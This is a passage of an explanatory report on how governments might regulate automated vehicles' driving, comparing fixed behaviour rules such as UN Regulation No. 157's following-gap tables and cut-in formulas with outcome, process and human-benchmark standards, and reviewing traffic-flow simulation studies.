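# Regulating how automated vehicles drive: fixed driving rules or outcome standards

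## What a vehicle regulation can fix: design, behaviour, results or process

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that can drive itself, at least on some roads and for some of the time. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that steer, accelerate, brake and signal while the system is on. *Automated Vehicles* (2020), a consultation paper by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, Britain's official law reform bodies, takes this definition from SAE International, an engineers' society. Choosing the destination is not part of the driving task. Cruise control and lane-keeping assistance do not count as an ADS, because a human driver must still watch the road.

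Every ADS has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the manufacturer intends it to work. One system may drive only in slow motorway traffic. Another may carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but only within a mapped part of one city. A claim that an ADS is safe means little unless the reader knows its domain.

Governments now have to decide whether the law should specify how an automated driving system drives, how safe it must be, or what process the manufacturer must follow to make it safe. Existing vehicle law gives only limited guidance because its drafters never expected the vehicle to do the driving.

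### The car and the driver

Before automation, governments regulated the car and the driver separately. Vehicle rules covered brakes, tyres, lights and crash protection, while traffic law, driving tests and licences covered the person at the wheel. *A Regulatory Framework for Autonomous Vehicle Deployment and Safety* (Vincent, 2021) explains that the United States also divides this work between levels of government. Vincent is a former chief counsel of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator. Federal standards cover vehicle components, while the states test, license and police drivers. Federal law bars states from setting vehicle design rules that would conflict with a federal standard.

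An ADS falls between the two. It is part of the vehicle, so the driving examiner has no authority over it. But it also does the driving, and the federal standards that Vincent describes do not cover the unit that controls braking and turning, because a person used to do that. Vincent's example is the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian. According to Vincent, the system detected something crossing the road in time to brake, but did not classify it as a human being because it was not at a crosswalk. A brake standard would not address that error, and an ordinary driving test would be unlikely to look for it, since an examiner assumes that the candidate can recognise a pedestrian.

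Regulators can fix part of the problem by redrafting existing rules. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* of December 2025 describes a review of 81 federal standards, whose drafters had assumed a human driver. Some test procedures depend on a person operating the controls. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that expert groups at the United Nations had submitted 92 amendment proposals across 88 regulations by June 2026. Such changes help a vehicle without a steering wheel qualify under the old rules, but they do not settle how it should drive.

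Software updates are a further problem because they can change how thousands of vehicles drive long after an official has examined the type. Feddes (2016) points out in *Legalisation for Automation*, a paper from the Dutch vehicle authority, that European law concentrates on admitting a vehicle to the road and assumes that it will then stay the same for life.

### Type approval and self-certification

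Under type approval, which European countries use, an authority approves a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. A 1958 UN treaty lets countries recognise one another's approvals. Each country that issues approvals names an approval authority, which may appoint outside technical services to carry out tests and inspections. Under self-certification, which the United States uses, the manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets the federal standards and the regulator checks afterwards. Self-certification works best when the standards are written in objective terms, as US law requires. The United States belongs to a separate 1998 treaty. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), countries in that treaty agree on a global text, and each then either starts its own process to bring some or all of it into national law or explains in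 writing why it cannot.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted its new framework on automated driving on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to the 1958 treaty and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 to the 1998 treaty. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the 1958 treaty's members of the draft on 30 July, and it will take effect unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. A UN workshop on how to apply the two texts first met on 15 October, as GlobalAutoRegs (2026) records, and its tasks include proposing amendments.

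### Five levels and one hazard

The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, part of an American study of high-hazard industries, classifies regulations by whether they require an action or a result, and by whether they address one cause of a problem or the whole problem. The federal standards for brakes and lights each address one cause. The federal fuel-economy rule addresses the whole problem, since it sets an average for a manufacturer's fleet and lets engineers decide on weight, engine size and aerodynamics.

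A regulation for automated vehicles can set requirements at five levels: design, behaviour, the result of a defined test, the result across a fleet, and the manufacturer's process. A single hazard can show how they differ. An ADS is following a car at 60 km/h when the car ahead brakes hard.

Some arithmetic is useful first. At 60 km/h a vehicle covers 16.7 metres each second. Call that speed v, and suppose that both vehicles are travelling at it. The car ahead slows at a rate a, and the ADS begins to brake r seconds later, at a rate b that is no greater than a. The ADS stops without a collision if the gap beforehand was larger than

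v × r + v²/2b − v²/2a

If both vehicles brake equally hard, the last two terms cancel, and the gap has to cover only the distance travelled during the reaction time. That distance is 8.3 metres for a system that responds in half a second and 25 metres for one that takes a second and a half. If the car ahead slows at 8 metres per second squared and the ADS slows at only 6, either system needs another 5.8 metres.

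A design rule could require particular equipment, such as a forward-facing radar, which an inspector can check for in minutes. But the radar affects the hazard only indirectly, by shortening the reaction time, and the manufacturer could still program the vehicle to follow four metres behind the one ahead. The rule would also exclude a competitor whose cameras allowed an equally quick response.

**Behaviour.** The regulator sets the gap itself. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h to stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the car ahead. The vehicle may use any sensors and code that maintain this distance. The quick system must therefore stay as far back as the slow one, though it needs less than a third of the space. If the slow system also has the weaker brakes, it needs 30.8 metres, so it would hit the car ahead even when keeping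 the legal minimum gap.

**Result in a defined test.** The regulator might instead have a target vehicle brake at a stated rate on a test track and require the ADS not to touch it. The manufacturer can pass with either a long gap or a fast reaction. A system with slow reactions and weak brakes would fail this test, though it could pass the gap rule alone. The test doesn't show whether the ADS would avoid a collision on a wet road, or with a car that cut in one second before braking.

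**Result across a fleet.** A regulator could set a ceiling on rear-end crashes per million kilometres, or on injuries of every kind. The manufacturer would then decide following distance, braking and even which roads to use. But someone has to count the crashes, and the vehicles have to drive enough kilometres for the count to be reliable. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, warns that regulation by results can work poorly where regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor the performance they want.

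**Process.** A process rule requires the manufacturer to identify hard braking ahead as a hazard, choose a response, test it, keep records, and monitor what happens after sale. The law itself specifies no gap, test or crash rate, so an assessor could accept a gap of ten metres from one manufacturer and insist on 25 from another if their vehicles' reaction times differed. The manufacturer's standing procedures for this work are its safety management system, and its argument that the vehicle is safe enough, with the evidence, is its safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the safety case the "organizing mechanism" of the draft global rules.

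Comparison with a human driver is a way of deciding how good the result has to be, not a sixth level of regulation. A regulator can ask whether a competent and careful person would have stopped in time in the test above, or whether such people would have had fewer crashes over the same million kilometres. In practice, laws combine these levels and the human comparison. According to UN News (2026), the new UN rules combine safety management and continuous monitoring with a requirement that the vehicle match or exceed a competent human driver.

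### What "performance-based" means

The National Academies note that "performance-based" is usually a term of approval in regulation, while "prescriptive" is often a criticism. They also note that professionals use "performance-based" for two quite different kinds of rules: those on the measured result of one component, and those on how a firm manages its risks.

Writers on automated vehicles have stretched the term further. NHTSA calls the federal vehicle standards "performance requirements", in contrast to requirements for a particular design. In a paper that Intel supported, Vincent describes a set of safe-distance formulas as a promising "performance standard", though the formulas govern behaviour. Intel's subsidiary Mobileye had contributed to them. Feddes proposes "Performance Based Requirements" and gives a very open example, that on highways the vehicle should drive like a human-driven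 car, predictably and within traffic law.

The new UN rules have been described in the same terms, but the drafts mostly regulate process. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), the engineer Siddartha Khastgir welcomes the rules as "uniform performance requirements", and the trade publication Autonomous Vehicle International calls their safety standards "outcome-focused". According to the UN session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

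*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) classes a rule that vegetation must remain "at least three feet away" from a railway track as a performance standard. The railway can mow, spray or pave, so the rule sets a result and leaves the method open. By the same reasoning, a minimum gap to the car ahead is a performance standard, because the manufacturer may use any software that keeps it. But keeping a gap is also part of driving itself. When the product is also the driver, a required gap of 26.7 metres is an outcome from the software engineer's point of view and a prescribed action from the road user's. Two people can therefore agree that regulation should be performance-based and still disagree about whether the law should contain a minimum gap, and much of the dispute over automated vehicles is of this kind.

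One distinction Coglianese and Nash draw between rules is how close the thing a rule fixes is to the harm it is meant to prevent, and this is a better guide than the rule's label. A required following gap is some way from the harm, a collision test is nearer, and a fleet's injury rate is nearer still. They note that even a broad target can become restrictive in practice if firms may prove compliance only with a modelling method the regulator prescribes. A target can also be too broad. The Mercatus Center repeats a saying from inside the US aviation regulator that the purest performance standard is "Be safe," which is too general to use.

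So it is clearer to distinguish three kinds of requirement. A behaviour rule sets how the vehicle must drive. An outcome standard sets the safety result and lets the manufacturer decide how the vehicle drives. A process rule sets how the manufacturer must manage, test and document safety.

### Precise rules and open standards

Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards by when the content of a command is decided. "Keep 26.7 metres at 60 km/h" is a rule in this sense, because the lawmaker works out the distance before anyone drives, while "keep a safe distance" is a standard, because a court or regulator works out afterwards what was safe in the particular case.

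Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice as largely one of cost. Rules typically cost more to write, while standards cost more to apply, both for people deciding what to do and for whoever judges them later. If writing the rule costs an extra W and each use of the standard costs an extra u, the rule is cheaper once the number of cases exceeds W/u. This favours rules for frequent, similar cases and standards for varied ones, because writing rules for varied cases would mean paying W again for every kind of situation, including many that hardly ever occur.

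Driving involves many situations that are common and uniform, and many that are rare and varied. Vehicles follow one another constantly and in much the same way, so the gap between them suits a rule. A mattress on the carriageway, or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, is rarer and seldom takes quite the same form twice. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what the law wants when they can find out what that is with little effort or expense, which also favours rules.

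Automation probably weakens this second advantage. Millions of human drivers cannot each take legal advice on what a safe distance is, but a manufacturer can study the question once for its whole fleet. The regulator then has to judge the distance the manufacturer chose, perhaps with better data than the regulator has.

A regulation's precision does not depend on its level. A fleet crash rate can be an exact number, while "drive considerately" governs behaviour but is entirely open to interpretation. A rule can also be complex, since a table of gaps for every speed and road surface would still be a rule. Such a table would reduce the two errors in the braking example, where a single figure held back the quick system for no safety benefit and let the slow one crash, but it would take more work to write and check.

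Four positions follow from these choices. Supporters of fixed driving rules want the law to state how the vehicle must drive, so that manufacturers, officials and other road users can all know this in advance. Supporters of outcome standards want the law to state how safe the result must be and leave the driving to the manufacturer. Process regulation would require the regulator to examine how the manufacturer finds, reduces and tracks risks. A human-driver benchmark would require the ADS to drive at least as safely as a described human driver, usually a competent and careful one.

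## The case for fixed driving rules

The first advantage of a fixed driving rule is that it can be exact, with a number anyone can look up. An engineer who knows that the minimum gap at 60 km/h is 26.7 metres can design for it, and an inspector can measure whether the vehicle keeps that gap without waiting for a crash. Seiniger, in *Automatic Braking Systems and Blind Spot as Examples for New Approaches*, describes test equipment that typically locates a vehicle to within ten centimetres, which leaves little room to dispute a breach.

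A shared minimum following gap also limits what manufacturers can gain at other people's expense. A vehicle that follows closely loses less time to drivers who pull in front of it, and its passengers may feel less held up. But much of the extra risk falls on the people in the car ahead, who had no say. If every manufacturer chose its own gap, the most cautious one's vehicles would take slightly longer to complete a journey than its rivals' vehicles, which would put pressure on it to shorten the gap. A legal minimum removes that pressure. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to Regulation No. 157, so a manufacturer faces the same minimum in many markets.

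Fixed rules also help other road users, who won't have read the manufacturer's safety case, predict how an automated car will behave. A driver deciding whether to pull out in front of one needs a rough idea of how it will respond.

Seiniger, of Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, adds a more technical argument. Type approval has traditionally relied on a few precisely described tests, and a vehicle that passes them meets the requirement. This works well for mechanical parts, because a part that survives the hardest test will generally survive the easier ones. But an emergency braking system might stop a vehicle in time at 60 km/h and fail at 40, because software's performance need not change steadily with speed. The manufacturer can also tune the software to the test. Seiniger cites the 2015 emissions scandal, in which vehicles worked as intended during approval but not in real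 driving.

The remedy Seiniger describes is a numerical requirement for the whole operating range. UN Regulation No. 131, on emergency braking for heavy vehicles, sets out such requirements in a table. A lorry of more than eight tonnes must avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at closing speeds of up to 70 km/h. At 80 km/h it may hit at no more than 28 km/h, and at 90 km/h at no more than 42 km/h. The technical service may test at other speeds in the range. It may also test beside a metal guardrail, because the list of excluded conditions does not mention guardrails. Outside the listed conditions, the system still must not switch itself off or "unreasonably switch the control strategy". European law now also lets authorities in other member states retest an approved type, so the manufacturer cannot predict which combination of speed and surroundings someone will test.

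This is a good argument for numbers, but it does not favour behaviour rules over outcome standards. The speed at which a lorry hits its target is an outcome, and the manufacturer decides how to achieve it. A minimum gap has the same advantage over a track test because it also applies at every speed in its table. Seiniger also concedes that authorities have to run more tests, that the tests differ from one approval to the next, and that technical services need a deep understanding of where a system might fail. It is also unclear how they should establish that a change of strategy was unreasonable.

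### The numbers in UN Regulation No. 157

The most developed set of numerical driving rules is in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The driver can stop driving while the system is on but must take over when alerted. The current version, in force since January 2023, allows speeds of up to 130 km/h.

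At speeds up to 60 km/h, the regulation sets a minimum time gap to the vehicle ahead. The minimum following distance is this gap multiplied by the automated vehicle's speed.

| Speed (km/h) | Cars and vans: time gap (s) | Cars and vans: distance (m) | Buses and heavier lorries: time gap (s) | Buses and heavier lorries: distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
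| 20 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30 | 1.3 | 10.8 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| 40 | 1.4 | 15.6 | 2.0 | 22.2 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 20.8 | 2.2 | 30.6 |
| 60 | 1.6 | 26.7 | 2.4 | 40.0 |

Manufacturers interpolate between the rows, so a car at 45 km/h needs a gap of 1.45 seconds, or 18.1 metres. The time gap grows with speed, so the distance grows faster than the speed does. When the speed doubles from 30 to 60 km/h, the distance grows to about two and a half times its length.

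A gap rule alone does not prevent every collision, as the earlier example of hard braking showed, so the regulation also requires a result. The system must avoid hitting a leading vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in and left less than the minimum gap. If a vehicle needs a gap of 30.8 metres to do this at 60 km/h, its manufacturer must make it keep that gap or improve the vehicle so that it needs less.

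**Cut-ins.** When another vehicle moves into the lane at a lower speed, the system has only limited room to react. The regulation uses time to collision, the seconds until the two would touch if neither changed speed or course. If v is the closing speed in metres per second, the system must avoid the collision whenever

time to collision > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35

The 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared. Braking at that rate removes a closing speed of v over a distance of v²/12 metres. Dividing that distance by v gives v/12, the time to collision at which full braking would only just prevent a crash. The added 0.35 seconds is equivalent to a delay before the brakes take full effect.

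Suppose the automated car is travelling 10 metres per second (36 km/h) faster than the car cutting in. The threshold is 10/12 + 0.35, or 1.18 seconds, which is a gap of 11.8 metres at that closing speed: 8.3 metres for braking and 3.5 for the delay. A collision is a breach of the regulation if the gap is 12 metres, but if it is 11 metres, the system must still try to reduce the harm and this clause does not require it to avoid the collision. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the threshold rises to 2.02 seconds, or 40.3 metres.

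The drafters chose to measure the gap when the intruding car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The duty applies only if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then. In the example, the automated car would close another 7.2 metres in that time if it did not brake, so it would have been about 19 metres away when the movement became visible. The duty also depends on the other car keeping a steady speed, so it does not cover a driver who cuts in and then brakes.

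The cut-in clause is an outcome standard for one precisely described situation. The table of following distances and the lane-change limits are fully behaviour rules.

In an ordinary lane change, the automated vehicle must not force a driver approaching from behind in the other lane to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared. The calculation allows that driver 0.4 seconds to react after the manoeuvre starts if the automated vehicle had already been moving sideways for at least one second with the approaching vehicle in full view of its sensors, and 1.4 seconds otherwise. Throughout the lane change, the distance between the two vehicles must be at least as long as the automated vehicle travels in one second.

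Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of automated driving regulations on traffic flow*, write this as a formula. If u is the automated vehicle's speed, d is how much faster the other vehicle is going and t is the reaction time, the required distance is

d × t + d²/(2 × 3) + u × 1

For an automated car at 100 km/h and another approaching at 130 km/h, this comes to 42.7 metres with the shorter reaction time and 51 metres with the longer one.

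If the sensors detect no vehicle behind, the system must assume that one is approaching from just beyond their range at 30 km/h over the speed limit, up to a maximum of 160 km/h. On a road with a 130 km/h limit, an automated car at 100 km/h would need to see about 81 metres behind it before changing lanes. The regulation achieves this without prescribing a radar or a camera. A manufacturer with weaker sensors can still comply by changing lanes only at higher speeds, where the difference in speed between the car and the assumed vehicle is smaller.

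The limits are looser when the vehicle has to leave its lane because the driver has not responded to a request to take over. The approaching driver may then have to brake at 3.7 metres per second squared, and the remaining gap can fall to half a second if the vehicle is moving towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder. The drafters accepted more disturbance to other traffic to get a vehicle with an unresponsive driver out of the way.

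### Where the numbers stop

Above 60 km/h, the table of minimum following distances no longer applies, and the vehicle must instead keep the minimum distance set by the traffic rules of the country where it is driving. It must still keep a safe distance and avoid hitting a leading vehicle that brakes fully. These two requirements matter a great deal at such speeds because national rules may not specify an exact distance or may set a very short one.

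According to oesterreich.gv.at's *Safety distance*, a driver in Austria commits a recordable offence by following with a gap of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, which is 7 to 14 metres at 130 km/h. Those are penalty thresholds, and drivers also have a general duty to adjust their distance to the car in front. But 14 metres is only about half the gap the UN table requires at 60 km/h. An automated car could not lawfully follow that closely at 130 km/h. The table does not cover that speed, but the car must still avoid a collision if the car in front brakes fully. Even with a half-second reaction and equally good brakes, it would need a gap of 18 metres.

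The rules set no specific speed for bad weather. The system must "adapt the vehicle speed to infrastructural and environmental conditions", with tight curves and inclement weather as examples. The manufacturer decides how much to slow down in heavy rain, and the technical service judges whether that is enough. The table of following distances also has no separate column for wet roads, but this matters less than it might seem. A wet surface reduces braking for both vehicles, and if they still brake equally hard, the automated car needs no more space than in the dry. The danger is greater when the obstacle is stationary, because the car needs more distance to stop and there is no vehicle ahead whose braking distance also increases.

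The pedestrian rule changes in a similar way. Up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian crossing at no more than 5 km/h if the expected point of impact is within 0.2 metres of the vehicle's centre line. At higher speeds, it must "implement strategies to reduce the potential for a collision".

The drafters are most candid in paragraph 5.2.5.4, where they recognise that the system may not fully meet the requirement to detect and respond to collision risks outside the conditions they have described. Even in those cases, the system must not deactivate or unreasonably change its strategy, and the manufacturer has to demonstrate this in the safety assessment. Seiniger recommends the same clause, which raises the same difficulty of proof.

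So a regulation often treated as the model of fixed rules has exact figures for a few common situations and general duties for the rest. There is still a case for fixing the common ones. Following another vehicle takes up much of motorway driving, so the following distance is worth defining even if the regulation fails to define good driving around a fallen load. But somebody has to judge the manufacturer's choices in every situation without a number.

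### Raising the speed limit without extending the table

The original regulation had no break at 60 km/h. Lane keeping systems could drive no faster than 60 km/h at the time, so a table that ended there covered every permitted speed. The copy of the earlier text on Lexploria has the same figures for cars but does not limit them to lower speeds.

Germany proposed the increase to 130 km/h in September 2020. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, part of an archive of UN papers, records that eleven delegations, including China, France and the United Kingdom, broadly supported it. Switzerland opposed the increase, partly because it was revising its own traffic rules on the assumption of a 60 km/h limit. Japan, Canada and the United States did not support it either. At the same meeting, the manufacturers' association OICA introduced a paper requesting several clarifications, including one headed "Traffic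 Rules and Safety Distance to the front". The relation between the UN following distance and national law was therefore already in question before the speed limit rose.

The drafting group returned to following distance in spring 2021. GlobalAutoRegs' *Special Interest Group on UN R157* (2021) lists papers on it from Japan and from KATRI, a Korean vehicle-testing institute. By September the group had settled on distances "in line with traffic rules", according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021). The British expert who presented the group's progress also listed smooth driving to avoid "string instability", the tendency of a line of vehicles to amplify a disturbance, so that light braking at the front becomes hard braking further back.

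The session report gives no reason for the choice, but two explanations fit the sequence of events. The first is legal, because the regulation already required the vehicle to obey the traffic rules of the country it was in. A UN following distance for motorway speeds would have put it under two minimums, which could easily differ. CEDR, the association of European road directors, cites a European directive under which cars in road tunnels should normally keep two seconds apart and heavy goods vehicles four.

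The other explanation is the effect on traffic. The table adds a tenth of a second to the gap for every 10 km/h. If it continued to 130 km/h, the required gap would be 2.3 seconds, or 83 metres. Even a 1.6-second gap would be 58 metres at that speed. Human drivers would often pull into a gap that large, and a road authority might worry that the motorway would carry fewer vehicles. The legal explanation has slightly better support, because the phrase in the report refers to traffic rules.

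The UN's vehicle forum adopted the higher limit in June 2022. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) summarises the first four supplements that followed, none of which concerns following distance. The fourth, from June 2025, restricted ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle. It also allowed heavy buses and the largest lorries to change only into lanes with a speed limit for all kinds of vehicle. On a stretch of motorway with no general limit, the system cannot assume that an unseen vehicle is doing 30 km/h over the limit.

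Because the regulation relies on national law, an authority in one country can approve a system that will have to follow different traffic rules in several others. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) reports that the UN working party on automated vehicles adopted the latest proposal to address this, a draft seventh supplement, in September 2026. Manufacturers would have to explain how they identify the traffic rules in each territory and what testing they have done for it. The approving authority would have to consult the authorities of the other countries at least 30 days before granting approval. The vote is due in March 2027. A single following distance for all speeds would have avoided at least the part of this work that concerns following, although the countries would first have had to agree on that distance.

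### Numbers in the European Union's and China's rules

Regulation No. 157 covers one kind of driving on one kind of road. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles, which do not depend on a driver to take over. It applies to carrying people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route between two points, and to parking a car in a designated facility. The European Commission has since amended it, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026.

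A table of following distances for motorways is of limited use for a shuttle in a town centre, which meets junctions, cyclists and delivery vans. The drafters therefore built the assessment around traffic scenarios. They set parameters for those scenarios and require the manufacturer to show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk in them. Many of the regulation's numbers therefore describe the situation that the vehicle must handle. The regulation also defines time to collision for both crossing paths and following, so that the manufacturer and the authority calculate it the same way at a junction.

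The definitions adopted in 2022 fix a few actions exactly. A vehicle that can also be driven manually may switch between manual and automated driving only at a standstill. After an emergency stop, a person on board or at a remote station may ask the vehicle to move to a better place nearby, at no more than 6 km/h. Much as in No. 157, the manufacturer may reduce the top speed as part of its strategy for bad weather, but the definition gives no figure for the reduction.

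The European Commission's regulation treats risk as unreasonable if the overall level is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. It also requires a safety management system and reporting from vehicles in use, so fixed numbers play a smaller part in it than in UN Regulation No. 157.

China appears to want more detail than the new global rules contain. GlobalAutoRegs reports that at a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft global text, with "additional and more detailed provisions". This is significant because a large car-producing country started from this mainly process-based text and still saw a need to add to it. But the added provisions could just as easily concern test procedures or documents as following gaps, and the session report lists no figures. They are therefore stronger evidence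 of demand for more specific rules than of demand for fixed driving behaviour.

### Traffic flow

The most common practical objection to a fixed gap is that it wastes road space. A simple calculation makes the problem look serious. If cars are 5 metres long and stop 2.5 metres apart, one lane at 60 km/h can carry about 2,480 cars an hour when drivers add a one-second time gap to that distance. With the 1.6 seconds in the UN table, it can carry about 1,760, nearly 30% fewer.

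Alms and Wagner, in *Traffic capacity constraints from level 3 control transitions*, tested the effect in a fuller simulation at the German Aerospace Center. They modelled about five kilometres of two-lane motorway west of Berlin and adjusted the model to match counts from road detectors. The automated cars kept an average gap of 1.6 seconds and the human car drivers about one second. Goods vehicles always made up 15% of the traffic, and the automated share rose in steps from zero to 85%. For each mix, they searched for the highest flow the road could carry, using twelve runs with different random arrivals.

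When the automated cars drove through without handing control back, the longer gap reduced maximum flow only slightly. It fell by about 100 vehicles an hour, from roughly 3,500, as the automated share rose to 40%, and began to recover beyond 50%. Alms and Wagner attribute the recovery to more uniform traffic, because automated cars vary less in speed and uneven human driving reduces capacity.

This result helps the case for fixed gaps, though it depends on how steadily the automated cars drive. The model assumed that they would not amplify one another's braking, but tests of real cars with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the vehicle ahead, have found that they can. The rule's actual downside could therefore be larger than the simulation found. However, the simulation kept the 1.6-second gap at speeds of up to 100 km/h, while the regulation requires it only up to 60 km/h, so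 in this respect the simulated rule was stricter than the real one.

Handing control back to human drivers had a much larger effect. When every automated car did this at the end of the five kilometres, the maximum flow fell to about 1,450 vehicles an hour at an 85% share, a loss of nearly 60%. Each car slowed to open a larger gap before its driver took over. The car behind then had to do the same from an already lower speed, so the delay built up along the line. Confining the automated cars to the right-hand lane at up to 95 km/h, as one approved Mercedes-Benz system requires, cut the flow to 847 vehicles an hour.

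Spreading the handovers along the road helped, but the paper is inconsistent about the benefit, giving it as about 500 vehicles an hour in one passage and about 1,000 in another. *Investigating Traffic Effects of Control Transitions in Level 3 Conditional Driving* (Alms and Wagner, 2026), a later simulation study, again found that better timing recovered some of the loss but could not restore the original flow.

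These losses are a poor argument against a minimum gap. They occur because the system needs a human driver to take over where its operating domain ends, and a vehicle that could leave the motorway by itself would not cause them. They would also occur under an outcome standard if the manufacturer chose to open a large gap before each handover.

The lane-change limits might also improve traffic. Mattas and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examined 7,832 lane changes by human drivers on German motorways. In 43% of them, the gap to the vehicle behind was shorter than the regulation would allow an automated car. They then simulated a congested road section, with 30 runs for each share of automated vehicles. Average speed rose even when only a fifth of the vehicles followed the rule, and the number of lane changes stayed about the same. When a driver pulls in sharply,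 the vehicle behind has to brake, and the braking spreads backwards. With fewer of these manoeuvres, the spaces between vehicles grew.

The evidence is fairly narrow. The simulation reproduced less than 20 minutes of traffic on 434 metres of road, and it left out lane changes a driver has to make, such as those before an exit. It also varied only the lane-change rule, so it does not show what would happen if the same vehicles had to keep the longer following gap. Still, the result counts against the assumption that every restriction on automated driving must slow traffic.

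### Cut-ins

A related objection is that other drivers will keep filling the space in front of the automated car, so that it falls further back each time. But unless the car faces an emergency, the regulation requires it to restore its gap after a cut-in "at the next available opportunity without any harsh braking", so it does not have to brake immediately.

Each cut-in causes only a small delay. At 60 km/h, a 5-metre car that cuts in and keeps a one-second gap to the next car takes up 21.7 metres of lane, which puts the automated car 1.3 seconds further back. Ten cut-ins would delay it by 13 seconds. A passenger might find this irritating, and on a busy road the repeated slowing would affect the traffic behind, but these are modest drawbacks given the additional distance. The two-lane simulation allowed other vehicles to change lanes around the automated ones, so its flow figures already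 include some of the effect on traffic.

Supporters of fixed rules have a harder time showing that the cut-in formula demands enough. Alms, Couéraud and Wagner (2024), in *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO*, simulated cut-ins across a wide range of speeds, starting gaps and sideways speeds. They compared a car that did only what the formula in No. 157 requires with cars that used other driving models. The car that followed only the formula crashed in 15% of cases at up to 60 km/h and in 21% at 70 to 130 km/h. A car using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of safe-distance formulas, crashed in 5% and 10% respectively. The regulation's own model of a competent human driver did worse than both, crashing in 25% and 27%.

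The researchers deliberately included many extreme manoeuvres, so these results do not forecast crashes on real roads. But they do show that the legal minimum is well below what other simple models achieve. Alms and colleagues observe that even a simple real system could outperform the regulation in some cases, and they could not tell whether the drafters intended this.

A low minimum still excludes the worst systems, and manufacturers can exceed it. But a manufacturer that does no more than meet the formula has complied with that clause, even if better braking software is available to everyone. The remedy is to tighten the number as the technology improves, but the UN process is slow. Germany's proposal to raise the speed limit took more than two years to come into effect, even though most of the delegations that spoke had supported the change from the start.

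## The case for outcome standards

Supporters of outcome standards would take the slow revision of Regulation No. 157 as a reason to keep numbers such as the following gap out of the law. The public wants automated vehicles to injure fewer people. A following gap matters only so far as it reduces injuries, and a regulator who fixes the gap has to estimate that effect. If the law limits the injury rate instead, the manufacturer can lengthen the gap, shorten it or vary it with the weather, and is accountable for the injuries.

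The manufacturer is also better placed than the regulator to choose how to meet a requirement. It knows how quickly its system reacts and what its sensors miss in rain, while the regulator learns these things late and mostly from the manufacturer. Feddes observes that development is "always ahead of legislation", and proposes that the government state a requirement and each manufacturer put forward its own "acceptable means of compliance". For a motorway system, one company might build in a backup while another relies on connected technology, and both could qualify.

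No one can list every traffic situation in advance. Feddes mentions a human driver who accelerates above the speed limit to avoid a vehicle coming out of a side street. A strict speed rule would make that crash more likely, and a drafter who added an exception for it would still miss other cases. An outcome standard based on injury counts would include any injuries from such a crash, even if no one had foreseen it.

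The US regulator, NHTSA, has recently stressed another argument, that rules prescribing fixed methods lock in old technology. In a notice in the Federal Register (2026), it asked the public to identify "vestigial" safety rules that hinder a move to "technology-neutral, performance-based standards". Many existing standards assume the hardware of the 1970s or 1980s. NHTSA argues that such requirements "often ossify", so that manufacturers design for a particular test and lose sight of its safety aim. The law firm Covington (2026) reports that the agency received nearly forty comments. Some commenters cited rules on manual controls that may impede automated vehicles, and others cited brake and lighting rules that newer technology has made pointless.

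These complaints concern equipment and test procedures, and they apply only partly to driving behaviour. A minimum following gap favours neither cameras nor radar, but it could still prevent a better way of driving. For example, if vehicles could warn each other of braking by radio, they might follow more closely without added danger.

NHTSA has treated brake performance and driving decisions as separate subjects. In June 2026 it proposed to drop the requirement for a hand or foot brake control in vehicles that no human will ever drive, while keeping the stopping distances that every vehicle must meet, which are an outcome standard for brakes. Covington quotes the agency as saying that whether the vehicle brakes at the right moment is "an independent question" about the automated driving system. So the agency favours outcome standards in general but has not yet said what outcome it would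 require of the driving.

### What the outcome could be

Coglianese points out that outcome rules differ in how specific the outcome is, how to determine whether a firm has reached it, and who has to prove it. For automated driving, there are at least four candidates.

The simplest outcome standard is a fleet-wide ceiling on crashes or injuries. It is easy to understand, but a government has to choose the number. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) cites a survey of American officials who help write building codes, in which only 20% were comfortable specifying an acceptable number of deaths. A transport minister may be just as reluctant to sign a rule that permits a stated number of road deaths. The ceiling could also be so low that only one design could meet it. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* quotes the White House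 budget office's view that it is "misleading" to call a rule that only one design can meet a performance standard.

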